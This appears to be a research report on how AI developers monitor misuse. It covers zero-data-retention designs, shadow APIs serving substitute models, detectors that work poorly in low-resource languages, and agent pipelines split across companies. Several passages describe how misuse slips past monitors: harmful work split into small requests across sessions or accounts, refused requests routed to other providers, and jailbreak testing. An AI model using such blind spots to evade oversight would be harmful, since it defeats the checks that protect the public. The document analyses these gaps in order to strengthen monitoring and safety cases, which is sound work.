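On 19 August, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, explains the steps based on its reading of OpenAI's technical guide. When a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own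 cloud storage, where the customer must leave them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copy. When the automated analysis finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys.

Under this design, the system still does not keep an exchange that no classifier flags and that falls outside the sample. Suppose the sample is 5% of traffic, and a harmful project consists of 20 requests, none of which a classifier flags. On average, the system stores one of them. The chance that it stores at least two, the minimum for any comparison, is about 26%. OpenAI can improve on this by setting a low threshold for its classifiers to flag exchanges, but it would then store more innocent ones.

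Anthropic changed course at the start of September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The monitoring data stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen keys and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Businesses can choose customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue.

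Willing attributes the reversal to pressure from customers and notes that it followed OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic had probably been working on a change already, since two weeks between the announcements was hardly enough time for discussions with over 100 customers.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on |
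|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the detector | Anthropic; on some cloud platforms, the platform too | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who receives the flag | Whoever holds the data | The customer in full; OpenAI as category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read the flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
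| Who can act on the flag | Anthropic or the platform | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September, according to Convective, and by November its developer documentation listed it as a form of ZDR. Anthropic has been slower, and in late November its *Covered Models* still described the new safeguards as being introduced in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for their own internal business. On Amazon's cloud, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement.

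For these customers, Anthropic thus gave up the records it had called essential in August, and it did so before the replacement was ready. The risk may be modest, since Anthropic decides who is eligible and its blocking classifiers still run on these customers' traffic. But a safety case for Fable 5.2 cannot rely on cross-request detection for this traffic.

### When the customer is the culprit

Sending flags to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer is a victim and can find out which requests its own staff made and cancel the key. It also works when an employee misuses the model, if the people who review the flags don't answer to that employee.

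Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. If the owners of a small company that passes the eligibility check want help with an attack, the flag goes to them. They have no reason to act on it, and it warns them that the detector has noticed something. Anthropic's announcement doesn't state whether Anthropic also receives the flag or could suspend a customer because of one. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse, but if it doesn't receive the flag, it must first learn of the misuse from another source, such as a blocked request or an outside report.

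OpenAI is better placed here because it receives the category and severity of each alert and may take enforcement action, but it must decide whether to act without seeing the text. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is guilty, and in a given month the detector flags 90% of guilty customers and 0.01% of innocent ones. Among 10,000 customers, it will flag on average 0.9 guilty ones and one innocent one, so slightly more than half of the flagged customers are innocent. An innocent hospital can clear itself by sharing the flagged exchange. The guilty company will refuse, but so may an innocent law firm that is not allowed to share it.

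For such cases OpenAI has a further power, which it calls Safety Retention. When reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for certain models, then keep and read the exchanges that its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing. A customer who has been misusing the model will presumably then stop, or move to a model that nobody monitors. This ends the misuse of OpenAI's model but leaves the company with little evidence of what the customer had already done. The customer could also try to delete the earlier records from its own storage, although OpenAI's index should show that they are missing.

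Of the three designs, only Anthropic's original rule lets someone other than the customer read the evidence without asking the customer. The companies gave up this advantage in exchange for privacy. How much they lost depends on how carefully they choose their customers. A large, closely regulated bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for a weapons project. But Anthropic lets companies extend ZDR to the business customers of certain products built on its models, so it relies partly on those companies' screening. A safety case can reasonably count customer-held monitoring as a defence against thieves and rogue employees, but it should rely on screening and blocking classifiers to defend against a dishonest customer.

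Customer-held records also make measurement harder, because OpenAI can count its alerts but can't tell how many were correct unless customers report back. Gogia thinks the difficulty with OpenAI's design is verification more than feasibility, and observes that ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer without removing it.

### Official platforms and aggregators

Businesses can also buy access to a model from a cloud company that has an agreement with the developer. Claude is available through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, each with its own rules about records. On Bedrock and Google's platform, retained data stays with the cloud company. To use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, customers must let Amazon keep their prompts and replies for safety review by Amazon staff, but they need not share anything with Anthropic. Amazon also sells a separate service, Claude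 Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data. Two Amazon customers using the same model can therefore be monitored by different companies.

Cloud companies may also decide who gets an exemption. Customers who want to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud without having their prompts stored apply to Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

Amazon and Microsoft have large security teams and know their customers, so their monitoring isn't necessarily worse. But the developer's evidence about its own reviewers and detectors doesn't automatically apply to theirs. A safety case that covers every platform needs to establish how much traffic each platform examines, how many planted failures its reviewers find, and how quickly the developer hears about them. Comparing activity across accounts is also harder. Someone with one account each at Anthropic, Amazon and Google leaves three partial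 records, and nobody can combine them unless the companies have arranged to do so.

Aggregators such as OpenRouter sit between the developer and the user. The developer may see only the aggregator's account, and it learns only what the aggregator passes on about the person behind a request. If the aggregator is a known company that keeps track of its users, the developer can still ask it to investigate or close an account. The same is true of companies that host open models, except that they can keep serving the models without the developer's cooperation.

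### Shadow APIs

Nobody can make such a request of an unidentified seller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. An API is an interface through which one program calls another, and a shadow API is an unofficial service that sells access to well-known models in its own name without documenting where its answers come from. Buyers use them because official access is expensive, difficult to pay for or unavailable where they live. The researchers excluded official cloud platforms and aggregators like OpenRouter that disclose their routes.

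The researchers began with papers accepted at two leading 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those called a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92 (23%), the code pointed to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until no more appeared. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals whose identities were not transparent, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

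The 23% figure covers only researchers who published their code, many of them in countries where the official services are not available, so it is a poor guide to how much of a model's total traffic goes through shadow APIs. Academic code would also be unlikely to include the services that criminals use.

Zhang and colleagues examined three of the more popular shadow API services in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each service, 24 endpoints in all, and compared the answers with those from the official services. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% officially and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On competition mathematics problems, one shadow API fell 40 percentage points short of the official score for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other endpoints came close to the official scores, and another of the shadow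 APIs averaged only 2.6 points below them on mathematics and science.

The researchers used LLMmap to check which model each endpoint was running. The program sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. Two services claimed to sell access to OpenAI's GPT-5, but the model behind each most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. One of the two charged OpenAI's full price. But four of the eleven mismatches were with a newer or larger model from the same family, so not every mismatch meant a cheaper model had been substituted.

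The researchers tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised models in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the eleven flagged endpoints are very hard to explain as error. The match to a particular model is less certain, because the replies show only which known model is closest. The figures apply only to these three services in those months, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them to the other 14.

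A service can also pass the identity test without faithfully reproducing the model. All three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed despite their poor medical scores. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that the sellers had restricted the model's reasoning to save money.

### Unknown users and unreliable evidence

When a shadow API does call the real model, the developer sees the requests but not who sent them. Hundreds of strangers may share one account. A monitor looking for patterns over time may combine one person's question about a software weakness with another's about remote access and wrongly flag a single attacker. One attacker's requests may also reach the developer through several accounts. Closing an account cuts off innocent buyers too, and an attacker can find another seller. Every request leaves a record, so coverage may be 100%, but account-level review achieves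 very little.

There is some evidence of hidden use on a large scale. The Next Web reported that in a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which requires collecting a very large number of replies from those models. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its API from China, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support, so if the accusation is right, much of this traffic probably came from end users the developers had not knowingly accepted. An advisory from a rival government is weak evidence against any particular company, and distillation is not in itself illegal. But if whole companies can hide among a developer's customers, one person planning serious harm can do so more easily.

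When a shadow API substitutes another model, people can draw false conclusions about the original. Zhang and colleagues sent the endpoints harmful requests disguised by known jailbreaks and had a judge model rate the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. A researcher using any of the three would have concluded that Google's model was considerably safer than it was. Other errors made the original look less safe. One service's version of GPT-5 mini scored 0.05 on a test where the official model scored 0.01, which is five times as high, though the absolute difference is small.

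Incident reports have the same weakness. A user who complains that GPT-5 gave dangerous medical advice may have been talking to a much smaller model from another company, and OpenAI will find no matching conversation in its logs. Dismissing the complaint for that reason will sometimes be right, but it will sometimes mean ignoring a real failure in a channel OpenAI cannot see.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use official access where they can. Where they can't, the paper recommends publishing the exact address, model version and dates, and repeating the identity checks throughout the experiment, since a seller can change the model at any time. Before a developer cites a published jailbreak result in a safety case as evidence about its model, it should find out which service the researchers used and, if it was a shadow API, run the test again on the real model.

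## Languages in which detectors work poorly

When a registered user writes to a chatbot in Yoruba, the developer gets a complete record of the conversation and knows which account it came from. The monitor can still miss a harmful exchange, because developers train and test most detectors mainly in English. Coverage is 100%, but the detector's sensitivity in Yoruba is low or unknown.

If the monitoring dashboard shows almost no flags for Yoruba, either few failures happen in Yoruba or the detector doesn't recognise them. The developer can't tell which from the count alone, but can ask Yoruba speakers to read a sample of the conversations before the retention period ends.

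### Equal failures, unequal flags

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a month in each of two languages, A and B, and 1,000 conversations in each language contain a failure. The monitor examines every conversation, but its detector works much better in language A.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Failures flagged | 900 | 300 |
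| Failures missed | 100 | 700 |

If a developer counted flags as failures in its safety case, the assistant would appear to fail a third as often in language B as in language A. With a limit of 500 failures per million conversations in the top claim, language B would pass and language A would not, although both have twice the permitted number. The developer might then spend its safety budget on language A. If it has tested the detector only in language A and assumes 90% sensitivity in both languages, it will estimate 1,333 failures in total instead of 2,000.

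Trends in flag counts can also mislead. Suppose that a year later language A has 500,000 conversations a month and language B has 1.5 million, with the same failure rates. There are still 2,000 failures, but the flags fall from 1,200 to 900, which appears in the safety case as an improvement.

False alarms can reverse the comparison. If the detector also flags 0.01% of harmless conversations in language A and 0.1% in language B, the totals become about 1,000 and 1,300, and language B looks worse. A developer that knows both error rates for each language can correct the counts, but measuring those rates requires labelled examples in each language.

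### Why detectors do worse in some languages

Labeled examples are scarce in some languages, partly because those languages have little text online. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, lists about 605 million Russian documents in a large collection of web pages and only 280,000 in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Research on model safety is also uneven across languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications in 2025 and found that this gap was persistent and growing, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

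Qualified reviewers are also hard to find. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in ten African languages but had native speakers to check the translations in only four, with one person for each. AI models are not always an adequate substitute. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for 46 languages, used an AI checker to confirm that translated training examples had kept their harmful meaning. In an Amharic trial, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers then switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so examples in these languages went through fewer quality checks than those in better-served languages.

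People often mix languages and scripts in ordinary writing. *LionGuard 2* (2025) gives the example of Singlish, which can combine English, Chinese, Malay and local slang in one sentence. HaloGuard's developers had their translators write Hindi only in its own script, and they acknowledge that the classifier only partly covers mixed-language requests.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) tested a hate-speech moderation system on the same content in clean English and in a mixture of Tamil and English, with thresholds set on clean English. The decision changed in 26.5% of pairs. The system sent 29.7% of the mixed texts to human review, compared with 13.8% of the English ones, and its rate of false flags on harmless text rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. It performed even worse on text entirely in Tamil. In this case, weaker detection gave reviewers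 more work and less information.

Some harms depend on local context. *Opir* (2026) notes that certain culturally specific harms have no English equivalent, so translated English examples won't teach a classifier to recognise them. Whether something is harmful can also depend on the law. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian participants, who were judging the Cantonese replies, pointed out that it had already expired in Canada.

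### Measured error rates

Most published results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct). A safety case needs the two separately. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) report some sensitivity figures in *PolyGuard*. They ran their detector and several others on collections that contain only toxic or unsafe text, so the share flagged is the sensitivity.

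| Detector | English | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 93.7% | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.3% | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| MD Judge | 68.5% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

A company that chose DuoGuard for its English result and used it on Ukrainian text like this would miss more than 99% of the toxic messages. The collections differ in content as well as language (the Thai one consists of tweets), so language may not explain the whole gap. The correct labels are also uncertain. When Kumar and colleagues asked three people to label each of 50 items per language as harmful or safe, their agreement averaged 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

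HaloGuard is newer and misses much less. Its larger version missed 1.3% of harmful prompts in a mainly European group of languages, 9.3% in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 12.0% in Southeast Asian ones. But it also wrongly flagged 12.7%, 60.7% and 52.6% of the harmless prompts in these groups, respectively. If one in 1,000 prompts in South Asian languages is harmful, then out of 100,000 such prompts the classifier would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 60,600, or about 670 false alarms for every correct flag. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because such tests include many harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Even so, a team facing many false alarms would probably raise the threshold for a flag, and the classifier would then flag fewer prompts but miss more harmful ones. HaloGuard's training data includes seven African languages,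 but its results by language group do not cover them.

Abdullahi and colleagues cover African languages. They started from questions that experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules for an assistant, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. After machine translation and filtering, 2,307 test cases remained.

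The researchers ran eight specialised detectors and seven general-purpose models on these cases. One version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a detector that applies whatever rules its user supplies, had an F1 score of 97 out of 100 when the conversations and rules were both in English. It scored 85 when the conversations were in African languages and the rules in English, and 78 when both were in African languages. A larger version scored 95, 81 and 52. Keeping the rules in English therefore helped this detector considerably, though two others did better with translated rules. PolyGuard, which *Opir* calls the strongest open multilingual detector, scored between 58 and 61 in all three conditions. Its language gap was small only because it also did poorly in English. Its low scores may partly reflect the test, since PolyGuard uses fixed categories of harm and cannot apply new rules.

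When everything was in the local language, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili cases and 44% of the cases in Nyanja, a language of Malawi, though there were only 39 Nyanja cases. The researchers dropped Tumbuka, another Malawian language, because the machine translations were almost worthless. Detectors can't be tested this way in languages that translation software handles so badly, and they are unlikely to work well in those languages.

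Translated tests may also overstate how well detectors work. *AprielGuard* (2025) calls the scarcity of good multilingual benchmarks a major limitation, and its developers machine-translated English tests into eight languages. HaloGuard's developers found that AI translators tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished prose, so a detector may do well on translated tests and still miss what people actually type. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes a benchmark, LinguaSafe, that includes prompts written directly in its 12 languages, but these are only a fraction of the total.

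### Translating first or classifying directly

A developer can translate each conversation into English and run an English detector, or train one detector to read many languages. Translating first lets the developer focus on the English detector, and any improvement to it benefits every language. But translation takes time, which matters more for a blocking classifier than for offline review, and it can remove the slang or local reference that made a message harmful.

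*Translate, then Detect* compares translating text into English before classifying it with classifying it in the original language, using human-written text in 17 languages. Where the available original-language classifiers had been built for other kinds of text, the best combination of translator and English classifier separated toxic from harmless messages better in 13 of 16 languages. Where a classifier's training data matched the test data, translating first did better in only three of seven. Translation also helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translators, so it may raise average performance while widening the gap between languages.

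Translation models can also refuse to translate abusive text, in which case the classifier receives only the refusal. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested, but it sometimes made detection less accurate in languages with little data. The study also found that ordinary classifiers working on translations beat an AI judge in six of seven such languages. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

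Multilingual detectors depend on translation too, since their developers usually create the training data by translating English examples. *CultureGuard* (2025) warns that translation can turn an unsafe example into a safe one that is still labeled unsafe. Its developers translated each example back into English and checked whether an English detector still gave it the same label. In an early design of HaloGuard, the developers translated only harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding translated harmless examples reduced this fault but did not remove it.

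For a language with many users, a developer can build a local detector. *LionGuard 2* describes a small classifier for Singapore that had higher F1 scores than commercial and open competitors across 17 datasets. Building such a detector requires local data and expertise, so it is hardest for the languages with the weakest detectors.

### Multilingual tests by governments and developers

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise in which participants from eight countries and the European Union put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, then had an AI judge and human annotators assess the replies. The judge works as a detector, so how often it disagreed with the annotators indicates how well a language model can monitor in each language. The judge and annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but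 on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The amount of text available in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular judge will do, although most languages had few annotators and only one test run.

The judge and the annotator disagreed most often because a reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test.

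Judges with the same disagreement rate can have very different sensitivities. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge disagrees with the annotators on 15. Its sensitivity is 25% if all 15 are harmful replies that it accepted, but 100% if all 15 are harmless replies that it rejected.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 exchanges in ten languages. For frontier models, the difference in unsafe replies between languages such as Swahili and languages such as English had largely disappeared. A weak detector therefore has fewer failures to miss. A developer that sees far fewer flags per conversation in Swahili than in English also has more reason to suspect the detector.

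Developers' reports are little help in checking that suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but gives a single rate for all seven. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of replies were harmless. If each language counted equally, six languages at 96% and one just under 87% would produce the same average. Anthropic also ran these tests without its real-time detectors or offline monitoring, so the result doesn't measure how sensitive either is in any language.

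A safety case that relies on monitoring needs to state the monitor's sensitivity in each language and the number of test cases used to measure it. If a developer hasn't measured sensitivity in a language, the cautious choice is to treat that language as unmonitored. Low traffic is a weak reason to skip the test, because someone planning serious harm can use translation software to write in a language few customers use.

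## Agentic pipelines that no single party sees whole

An agentic pipeline is a system in which models plan, call tools and start other models over many steps. Several companies may each handle part of the work and have records only of that part. Even a monitor that works well can then miss a harmful task, because it receives only some of the steps.

### Following one purchase

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small manufacturer asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier of magnetic sensors, get three quotes and order samples. The manufacturer rents the agent from a software firm, which built it on an AI developer's language model. The model that receives the request, called the orchestrator, divides the job into parts and starts a sub-agent for each. One sub-agent looks for suppliers, another writes to them, and a third compares their quotes. The sub-agents use tools such as a web browser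 and an email account to reach outside services, here the suppliers' websites and a payment company.

| Step | Who may hold a record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The manager gives the task | The software firm | What the sensors are for, unless the manager explains |
| The orchestrator plans the work | The software firm and the model's developer | For the developer, the manager's identity and a reliable link to later requests |
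| A sub-agent does its part | The software firm and the developer of the sub-agent's model | For that developer, the overall task and the other sub-agents' work |
| The sub-agent calls a tool | The software firm and the tool's provider | For the provider, the reason for the call |
| An outside service responds | The supplier or payment company | Whether an agent placed the order, and on whose instructions |

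The software firm sees the most because it operates the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent's operator can generally see everything the agent produces, while a tool's provider sees only what concerns its own service. But the firm may decide not to store its customers' data, and it doesn't know what happens to the sensors after delivery.

The developer may have every request and still be unable to tell which ones belong together. A sub-agent often starts with a narrow instruction and none of the earlier turns, so its request looks to the developer like a new conversation, one of thousands from the same software firm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group its business customers' requests into agent sessions. It can do so for Claude Code, its own coding agent.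 When a developer's own staff run its agents, one company could in principle hold every record.

The links are weaker still when the sub-agents use models from different developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nine of which explicitly let customers choose among several developers' models. Customers may also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

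A user with some programming skill can also write an orchestrator and run it at home. No software firm is then involved, and only the user has a record of the plan. Getting that record after an accident depends on the user's honesty.

### Ordinary requests in a harmful sequence

If the manufacturer is instead a front for a military customer under sanctions, the agent takes the same steps and sends the same emails. No detector can distinguish the honest buyer from the dishonest one from a single request for a quote, because the wording is identical.

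Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes a similar case. A buyer in Russia, probably working for government and defence customers, used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic called the requests "individually mundane". The buyer's messages to suppliers concealed the final customer, but his or her briefings to a director openly described the plan as a way around European export controls. A monitor that read only the messages to suppliers would have seen ordinary trade and missed the strong evidence available from reading both.

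Some users split their work deliberately. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into small pieces across several sessions.

A complete set of conversations with a model does not always reveal misuse. An app studio in China used Claude to write messages for invented dating profiles while advertising its service as fully human. Its instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The crucial evidence was in the studio's advertising. The studio also used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies, so each provider had records of only part of the operation.

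Another platform in the report automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records of a user of that platform would contain mainly the requests Claude would accept. If the number of blocked requests from a customer falls, the customer may have stopped making them or may be sending them to another provider.

Comparing records across accounts helps somewhat. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that doing so in simulated traffic raised the share of harmful campaigns detected from 55% to 65.8% at the same false-alarm rate. The advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

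Anthropic's published cases include only misuse that it found, and it describes them as its most notable and novel finds, not as typical misuse. Two of the nine influence operations in the report came to light through outside tips, one of them from OpenAI, so Anthropic's own detectors were evidently not enough in those cases. Nobody knows how many operations escaped both the detectors and the informants. The published cases probably also overrepresent careless operators, such as one who produced false news about Bangladesh with a program called "fake_news_3.py".

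Anthropic also cannot see many operations after the planning stage. Once an influence operation is live, the company depends on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what became of it. In a surveillance case, the finished system ran on local models, so closing the builder's account stopped further design work but left the system running.

### What is known about agents in use

For the autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from business customers' traffic. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

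These figures are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But a person may have reviewed the work later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspect that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. To protect privacy, they left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so the study is least likely to show unusual misuse.

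Whole sessions give a better picture of how much freedom people allow an agent. In Claude Code, the typical stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some were evidently still watching. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but these cover only one product, used mostly for programming.

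Companies that build agents disclose much less. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Ten agents show their users a detailed trace of what they did. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. The researchers relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and on correspondence with the companies, only four of which gave substantive comments, so some companies may keep logs they don't advertise. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these three developers receive a large share of the agents' requests, though often without the context needed to interpret them.

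### Requests, sessions and campaigns

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of tool calls, so we can't tell from it how many sessions included such an action. If every session had 100 tool calls, every 100 sessions would include 80 irreversible calls. Those calls could all fall in one session or each in a different one, so the share of sessions with at least one could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. If the irreversible calls were independent of each other, that share would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

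The same problem affects failure rates. Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests a month, with 100 requests per session and 20 sessions per project. Fifty of these projects are harmful, and investigators would call them campaigns. Each campaign contains four openly harmful requests, all in different sessions.

| Unit | Total | With a failure | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000,000 | 200 | 2 |
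| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Projects | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The three rates describe the same behaviour, but the highest is 500 times the lowest. The definition of a failure affects the rate as much as the unit does. If the developer counts every request that served a harmful project, including the ordinary-looking ones, it gets 100,000 failures, or 1,000 per million requests instead of two.

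The published cases differ just as widely. The dating operation produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, from more than 4,700 fake personas to at least 25,000 real people. Anthropic also attributes to Alibaba a distillation campaign of over 151 million exchanges. Each counts as one campaign, but the distillation campaign was about 64 times as large by number of exchanges, while the dating operation was much larger by number of people deceived in conversation.

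Sampling can introduce the same distortion even when no one deliberately chooses a unit. Suppose 990 customers' agents make ten tool calls each and ten customers' agents make 10,000 each. The ten busiest are 1% of customers but account for 91% of calls, so a random sample of calls will mostly come from them. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents long workflows in this way.

The best unit to count depends on the harm. When an agent deletes the wrong files, each deletion does separate damage, so it makes sense to count actions. For the buyer evading export controls, the campaign matters, and it makes little difference whether it took 50 emails or 500. Developers can count requests exactly, but they can count campaigns only after somebody has linked the records. If investigators don't connect the two halves of one campaign, they will count it twice or miss it entirely.

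A safety case therefore has to state its unit and express the limit in its top claim in that unit. With the 2,000 requests per project in the example, a limit of one failure per million requests would allow a failure in as many as one project in 500.

### Identifying agents and linking their records

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that designers can have agents log their own activities automatically and in detail, which makes the agents' actions in some ways easier to follow than a human employee's. But getting separate companies to keep compatible records is difficult.

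Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would let a website or other service know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. In the sensor example, a supplier with a suspicious order could report it to the software firm, which could then find the matching session. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, just seven publish stable details by which websites can recognise them, and six imitate an ordinary person's browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that websites can check the signature against a key OpenAI has published. Builders have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it.

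Shared log formats would let two companies combine their records without first working out what each entry means. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, builds on two existing standards. OpenTelemetry, which programmers already use to follow requests through large systems, represents a run as a trace made up of smaller steps called spans. The other, from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes which people or programs produced something and what they made it from. Even with a shared format, companies could still refuse to hand over their records.

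The third proposal is to record which agent started which. According to *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, each log entry should show who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with what tool and on whose authority. A log that says only that "the agent" decided something doesn't distinguish an instruction from the agent's own choice. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) would have every agent produce its own trace, linked by identifiers to the traces of the agents above and below it. It calls attributing responsibility "structurally impossible" without such arrangements. This seems too strong, since investigators can sometimes find other evidence. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one operator through the servers they shared, although this took an investigation and linked traces would show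 the connection at once.

Records of who asked whom to act matter most when organisations disagree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers a case in which one organisation's agent passes a task to another's, the resulting action causes harm, and the two organisations dispute whether anyone authorised it. An outsider must then be able to check the record without trusting either side. One method is for every agent in the chain to sign its own contribution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this requires every participant to cooperate, which nobody can always enforce. If each participant independently had a 90% chance of signing, only 59% of five-step chains would be complete.

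Detailed records also slow the system down and take up storage. Recording risky actions in full and summarising the rest can reduce both problems. This works when an agent deletes a database, but it would discard much of the evidence against the buyer evading export controls, whose emails would all have counted as low risk. Deleting logs after a fixed period similarly discards evidence from long projects.

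Privacy is another objection. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. An identifier that doesn't name the user may still expose them when combined with the times and details of the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues also discuss concentration of power. A company that could link all these records would learn a great deal about its customers' business, and about people who never agreed to deal with it.

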